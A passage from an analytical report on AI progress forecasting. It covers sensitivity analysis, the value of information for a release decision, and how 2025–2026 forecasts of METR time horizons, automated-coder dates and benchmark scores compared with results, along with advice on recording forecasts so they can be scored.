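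That last rule matters for AI forecasts because different teams often build the measurement, extrapolation and decision models. If each team tests only its own model, nobody sees how the models interact. Saltelli and colleagues compare this to a scaffold made of several staircases, where one has to shake all the staircases at once to find out whether the scaffold is safe.

Their example of a wrong range comes from the planned nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain in the United States. The safety model combined 286 smaller models and assumed that between 0.02 and 1 millimetre of water a year would seep down through the rock. Then researchers found a chlorine isotope from atmospheric bomb tests at the depth planned for the waste, which implied a rate of about 3 metres a year, 3,000 times the top of the range. The model had treated the rock as uniform, although water could run through cracks.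 A Sobol analysis of the original range would not have revealed the error.

Searching for assumptions can reveal some of these problems earlier. After a Dutch public health institute calculated how many cases of childhood leukaemia power lines cause, reviewers listed 35 assumptions behind the result. The most influential assumptions also had the weakest support. The most doubtful ones were already built into figures the institute took from other fields. Similarly, a forecaster who starts from METR's time horizons adopts METR's assumptions about scoring and how long tasks take humans.

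Analysts have a reason to avoid global sensitivity analysis, because honest ranges can make the result too wide to use. An audit therefore works better if someone other than the model's builders does it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends independent testing of influential AI forecasting models, with transparent sensitivity analyses and regular comparison of predictions with outcomes.

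### The value of knowing an input

A developer mainly needs to know which uncertainty could change its decision. In the release example, the developer loses 2 units if it delays, and 10 if it releases and AI reaches the target within 6 months. When the developer uses a range for the transfer factor, the probability that AI reaches the target in that time is 27%, so it delays.

If the developer could learn the exact arrival date before deciding, it would delay only in the 27% of cases where AI arrives in time to cause harm. The expected cost would fall from 2 to $0.27 \times 2 = 0.54$. The difference of 1.46 is the value of perfect information, and no study can be worth more.

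Nobody can learn the date itself, but the developer can study the inputs. Straub, Ehre and Papaioannou (2021), in *Decision-theoretic reliability sensitivity*, work out what this is worth for an engineer who can either leave a structure alone or pay to strengthen it, which is a choice of the same form. Let $p(x_i)$ be the probability of arrival within 6 months once the developer knows input $x_i$. The developer would then choose the cheaper option, so the value of knowing $x_i$ is

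$$V_i = 2 - \mathrm{E}\big[\min\big(2,\; 10\,p(x_i)\big)\big]$$

The table gives this value for the three inputs, calculated with normal distributions for $d$, $k$ and $\log_2 f$.

| Input | First-order index | Chance that knowing it changes the decision | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer factor | 0.68 | 59% | 0.92 |
| Doublings needed | 0.17 | 36% | 0.26 |
| Doubling time | 0.10 | 9% | 0.01 |

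The assumptions rank in the same order as they do by Sobol index, but learning the doubling time is now almost worthless. Even if the developer learned that a doubling takes 6 months instead of 4, the probability of an early arrival would still be 19%, just under the 20% below which release is the better choice. Learning the transfer factor helps much more, because the developer should release if it is below about 1.4 and delay if it is higher.

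A real study would not measure the transfer factor exactly, but one that measured it to within a factor of 2 either way (one standard deviation) would be worth about 0.74, or 80% of the value of knowing it exactly. The developer should pay for that study if it costs less than 0.74 and finishes before the decision is due. A cheaper study of the doublings needed could still be the better choice if its value minus its cost is higher.

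Sobol indices and information values can disagree more strongly than this. The two are equivalent only if the loss grows with the square of the forecast's error. Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*, give an example with three systems resembling flood defences, each stronger and more expensive than the last. The middle one is the best choice on current knowledge. Learning the strength of the cheapest system is worth the most, €459,000, because the buyer could save money by choosing it if it proved strong enough. But its strength doesn't affect losses under the middle system, so its Sobol index for those losses would be zero.

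The same caution applies to Tadepalli's claim that better data on efficiency growth have the highest value of information. We can convert a share of variance into a value of information only after specifying a decision and its consequences. The claim is still plausible for many decisions. Finding out the rate of efficiency growth could move the chance of an explosion to anywhere from 0 to about 85%, while finding out the rate of staff growth could move it only to between roughly 20% and 80%. A government that would act on any chance above 10% would act whatever it learned about staff growth, so that information alone would be worth nothing to it.

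The value of information also changes as the developer learns more. Suppose a study shows that the transfer factor is exactly 1. The probability of an early arrival falls to 11%, and the developer now plans to release. Knowing the number of doublings is then worth about 0.50 instead of 0.26, and knowing the doubling time is worth 0.20 instead of 0.01, because either could reveal a danger the developer would otherwise miss. The developer should therefore recalculate these values after each study before choosing the next one.

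## How past error margins compared with what happened

The ranges in a sensitivity analysis are judgements, and the most direct way to check them is to compare them with what happens. Several forecasts of AI progress from 2025 and 2026 have reached their target dates or are close enough to compare with results.

### Three kinds of miss

Suppose a forecaster starts from a measured horizon, assumes that it doubles every $d$ days, and predicts the best horizon $s$ days later. If the true doubling time turns out to be $d'$, the miss, counted in doublings, is

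$$\log_2\frac{h_{\text{observed}}}{h_{\text{predicted}}} = \Delta_{\text{level}} + s\left(\frac{1}{d'} - \frac{1}{d}\right) + \Delta_{\text{instrument}}$$

If the starting level is wrong, for example because the starting horizon was too short, the forecast is off by the same number of doublings at every date. If the growth rate is wrong, the error grows the further ahead the forecast goes. A change in the way horizons are measured can also add a sudden jump, even though no AI has changed. For example, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 14.5 hours in February 2026 and at 12 hours in March, after correcting its fitting program.

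A single outcome shows only the sum of the three. Estimating the growth rate separately requires results from several dates, and isolating the instrument's effect requires measuring the same AIs both ways. When METR changed its task suite in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models with old horizon estimates, partly because some of the others were no longer publicly available.

The table compares eight forecasts with the latest results. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives the dates for an automated coder. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scores 18 months of forecasts, including those on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The November horizon comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays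 a news report on METR's update. According to that report, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

| Forecast | Date | Central value and range | Later result | Link that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues: 167-hour horizon | March 2025 | Late 2029 (80% range: late 2028 to early 2031) | About 40 hours in November 2026 | Extrapolation: growth rate |
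| Cotra: best horizon at the end of 2026 | January 2026 | 24 hours (20th to 80th percentile: 15 to 40) | About 12 hours in February, 40 in November | Extrapolation: growth rate |
| Lifland and colleagues: automated coder, Kokotajlo's date | August 2026 | November 2027 (80% range: January 2027 to April 2030) | Open | – |
| Lifland and colleagues: automated coder, Lifland's date | August 2026 | January 2030 (80% range: June 2027 to October 2070) | Open | – |
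| Todd: FrontierMath, end of 2026 | From August 2025 | 32% | 94% in September 2026, outside the range | Extrapolation: growth rate |
| Todd: LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | From August 2025 | 23% | 53% at the end of 2025, outside the range | Extrapolation: growth rate |
| Todd: 80% horizon, end of 2026 | From August 2025 | 6 hours (about 5 to 9) | On track in October | None so far |
| Todd: frontier AI revenue, end of 2026 | From August 2025 | $225 billion a year | Perhaps lower, but within the range | None so far |

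### METR's one-month horizon

The central date in Kwa and colleagues' forecast is still three years away, but we can already check the trend behind it. In December 2024, o1 had a time horizon of 39 minutes. Doubling every 212 days from there gives 6.7 hours by METR's update of 20 November 2026. Even a doubling time of 171 days, the fast end of its interval, gives only 12 hours. A horizon of 40 hours is 2.6 doublings above the central forecast of 6.7 hours.

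At 3.6 months per doubling, AI would go from 40 hours to 167 hours by July 2027, more than a year before the 80% range begins. The outcome would fall inside the range only if each of the two remaining doublings took about a year.

The starting level was probably about right, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour on both the old suite and the January one. By Costa's conversion, each doubling on the old suite counts as 1.21 doublings on the January suite, so the change of suite accounts for 0.7 of the 2.6 doublings in the miss. Faster growth would then explain the other 1.9. This split is rough because the November suite needs its own conversion.

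Kwa and colleagues were more confident in the slope of the trend than in any single horizon, because the horizons share many of their errors. That reasoning holds for errors in the data, but not for a real change in the pace of progress. A later version of their paper already contained a warning of such a change, since the new model o3 was so far above the long-run trend that a gap that large would occur by chance only 0.6% of the time. The forecast in that version still ran from mid-2028 to mid-2031.

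Other forecasters were also unsure which of the two trends to use. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated a doubling time of about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Extrapolating with 170 days, between the old and new paces, put 80% reliability on month-long tasks four years away. With 135 days, it would have been a little over three years away.

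### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

To go from five hours in November 2025 to 24 hours at the end of 2026, the time horizon would have to double about every 178 days. On that path, the best horizon in early February would have been 6.6 hours. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, released that month, was almost twice as high, but its 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours included 6.6. The interval also included Cotra's entire range for December, so the measurement alone was too imprecise to confirm or refute the forecast.

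Cotra revised the guess anyway in March, to over 100 hours by the end of the year, partly because of results on individual tasks. The suite had 19 software tasks with estimated human times above eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four of those reliably. AI agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take people weeks or months.

If the best horizon was 40 hours in late November and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will be about 52 hours at the end of December, though the newest models could raise that figure. A 52-hour result would make the January median too low by a factor of 2.2 and the March guess too high by a factor of about 2. It would also be above Cotra's 80th percentile, but that should happen one time in five, so it would not show that the range was too narrow.

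Replacing the forecast's assumptions one at a time with later estimates shows which one caused most of the error. Changing the starting horizon from five hours to 320 minutes, METR's January estimate for Opus 4.5, raises the prediction from 24 hours to only 26. Changing the doubling time alone, from 178 days to 131, raises it to 42 hours. The growth rate therefore explains nearly all of the miss. But METR published the 131-day figure two weeks after Cotra's forecast, and new tasks accounted for much of the change from 165 days. This makes it hard to tell how much of the miss came from a wrong growth rate and how much from the change in tasks.

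The forecast also went beyond what the original tasks could reliably measure. METR (2026) says in a progress report that those tasks mostly took people eight hours or less. In May, METR added its warning about measurements above 16 hours. Nearly all of Cotra's range is above 16 hours, so nobody could have scored the forecast properly without the new tasks.

Hours of human work may stop being a useful unit, too. Cotra points out that several people can share a month-long software project, but one person has to debug a failing test alone. If AI agents can also divide up long projects, an agent that reliably does 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size. A colleague of Cotra's proposed measuring a task's difficulty by how long a large team needs to finish it. If METR switched to that measure, forecasters would have to convert every existing forecast before scoring it.

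### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project has moved its predicted dates for AI milestones several times in 2026, though none of the milestones has arrived. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. They switched to METR's January suite, and Kokotajlo shortened the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and lowered the required 80% horizon from three years to one.

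By a rough calculation, the shorter initial doubling time mattered most. If the 80% horizon starts at 40 minutes and each doubling takes 8% less time than the one before, as in Lifland's median, the shorter initial doubling time brings the date forward by about a year, and the lower requirement by only about two months.

By August, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027. The AI Futures Project clarified that its forecasts now assume progress goes as fast as technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. Earlier forecasts were unclear about this, so part of any difference between old and new dates could come from a change in what was being forecast.

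The largest revision came in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher (an AI that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers) in 2027. In August, even Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance of one before 2029. The main reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this to a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. In the most aggressive of their August forecasts, a speed-up that large had less than a 4% chance.

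This is a clear miss if the 1.7 is right, but the 1.7 is an estimate. METR would not be surprised by an overall speed-up from 1.3 to 3. If AI causes 80% of that on a log scale, AI alone accounts for a speed-up of 1.2 to 2.4. METR also reports that much of the evidence has several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore can't easily check the observation that changed the forecast most.

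Lifland and colleagues then kept only the simulation runs that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, which gave a median date of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May made the median date later. Filtering like this is reasonable if the model is right and only its parameters are uncertain. But when a model gave the observation less than a 4% chance, its form may be wrong, and the remaining runs may match for the wrong reasons. The simpler extrapolations by Lifland and colleagues mostly gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

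The choice of measure also matters in scoring the AI 2027 scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%, and taking the median of those predictions gave 84%. In August, AI's speed-up of AI research was among the measures furthest behind the scenario, but by the November estimate it was five months ahead.

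### Too slow on tests, less so in real work

Todd counts three of five formal forecasts as correct within their error ranges, and the other two predicted slower progress than occurred. At least two of the three successes are provisional, because they concern the end of 2026. Other forecasters did worse. Most expected AI to reach an 80% horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Superforecasters, people with the best records in predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July.

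The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd, who had given AI a 7% chance of doing so by the end of 2027, writes that it seems to have solved one in September 2026.

Todd blames two errors for most of the slow forecasts. One was predicting a pace halfway between the long-run trend and the faster trend since 2024, but the faster trend continued. The other was treating all percentage-point gains as equal. Benchmark scores follow a kind of curve on which going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, so someone who sees the early step as only two points of progress will expect far too little later.

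The transfer factor can also cause error in the opposite direction. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures from inside AI companies. The extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is five doublings, or 18 months at the current pace.

Part of that gap may come from timing tasks with different groups of people. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers on a small set of METR's own code changes. If the companies measure tasks by how long they take staff who know the project, this alone could explain much of the factor of 33. Still, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the research group Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.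 Todd and most other forecasters also correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

### Why a few forecasts cannot establish calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if their 80% ranges contain the outcome 80% of the time, and likewise for other percentages. If three out of five 80% ranges contain the outcome, that is only weak evidence about calibration. A well-calibrated forecaster has a 26% chance of three or fewer out of five independent ranges containing the outcome, and a forecaster whose 80% ranges contain only half of outcomes has a 50% chance of three or more doing so.

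Thirty independent forecasts would be more informative. If a forecaster's 80% ranges contained only 60% of outcomes, a test with a false-positive rate below 5% would detect this overconfidence about 70% of the time.

AI forecasts are far from independent, because many of them depended on whether the faster trend since 2024 would last. If the results of $n$ forecasts have a correlation of $\rho$ with each other, they provide as much information as

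$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, five forecasts are worth 1.7 and thirty are worth 1.9. Even a thousand would be worth only two. More questions about the same 18 months add little, so a forecaster needs results from periods in which progress sped up, slowed down and stayed the same.

Agreement between methods can mislead for the same reason. In August, Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because extrapolations from time horizons, coding uplift and revenue gave similar dates. But the same person had chosen the parameters for all three, and the AI Futures Project acknowledged that its authors might have subconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views.

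Whether forecasts seem to overestimate or underestimate AI progress also depends on which forecasts are included. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records what it considers the loudest public predictions. By September, five of the eleven had been settled, and only one of those was right. The other four all overestimated how fast AI would progress. One, for example, was that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Bold predictions with early deadlines are the first to fail, so a small collection of them suggests that forecasters overestimate the pace of progress, the opposite of what Todd's collection suggests.

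### Wide ranges that contain the outcome

A correct range can still be too wide for some decisions. If the time horizon doubles every 131 days, METR's interval for Opus 4.6 implies that the 167-hour horizon would be reached between 176 and 652 days after the model's release. The developer with a limit of 913 days can act on this because the whole range is within its limit. But a developer that needs a year to build safeguards can't tell whether it has enough time, because a year falls inside the range.

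Lifland's August range for an automated coder covers 43 years, so almost any outcome would count as a success. A scoring rule should therefore reward narrow ranges as well as correct ones. The interval score does this. For an 80% range from $l$ to $u$ and an outcome $x$, it is

$$(u - l) + 10\max(l - x,\, 0) + 10\max(x - u,\, 0)$$

and lower is better. If the automated coder arrives in mid-2029, both August ranges contain the date, but Kokotajlo's scores 3.3 and Lifland's 43. Kokotajlo's range would have to miss by four years to score as badly. Measuring the wait on a log scale would penalise Lifland's long tail less.

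A long tail may accurately reflect a forecaster's doubt, and the rest of the distribution can still be useful. For example, Lifland gave a 10% chance of an automated coder by June 2027, which is enough to justify a precaution whose drawbacks are less than a tenth as bad as the harm it would prevent.

### Recording a forecast so that each link can be scored

A date and a range are not enough to work out later what went wrong. A forecaster should write down the following at the time:

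1. **The question.** State the milestone, the deadline, who will measure the result, and any conditions, such as no deliberate slowdown. Say what happens if the measurer skips a model. In August 2026, METR's page listed Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a horizon.
2. **The measurement.** Give the starting estimate with its interval, and the versions of the tasks, human times and fitting code.
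3. **The extrapolation.** Give a distribution for the growth rate, the start date of the trend, and a probability for each growth shape.
4. **The transfer factor.** Give its range and describe the real work that would test it.
5. **The decision.** Name the action at stake and the probability at which it would change.

If the forecaster saves the code and the random draws, someone else can repeat the replacement test used on Cotra's forecast, one link at a time. The forecaster should also predict intermediate results, such as the best horizon after three and six months, because a wrong growth rate will show up in those results long before the deadline. Whoever runs the tests should keep some old tasks in every new suite and run some old models on the new tasks, so that a change in the tests isn't mistaken for progress in the models.
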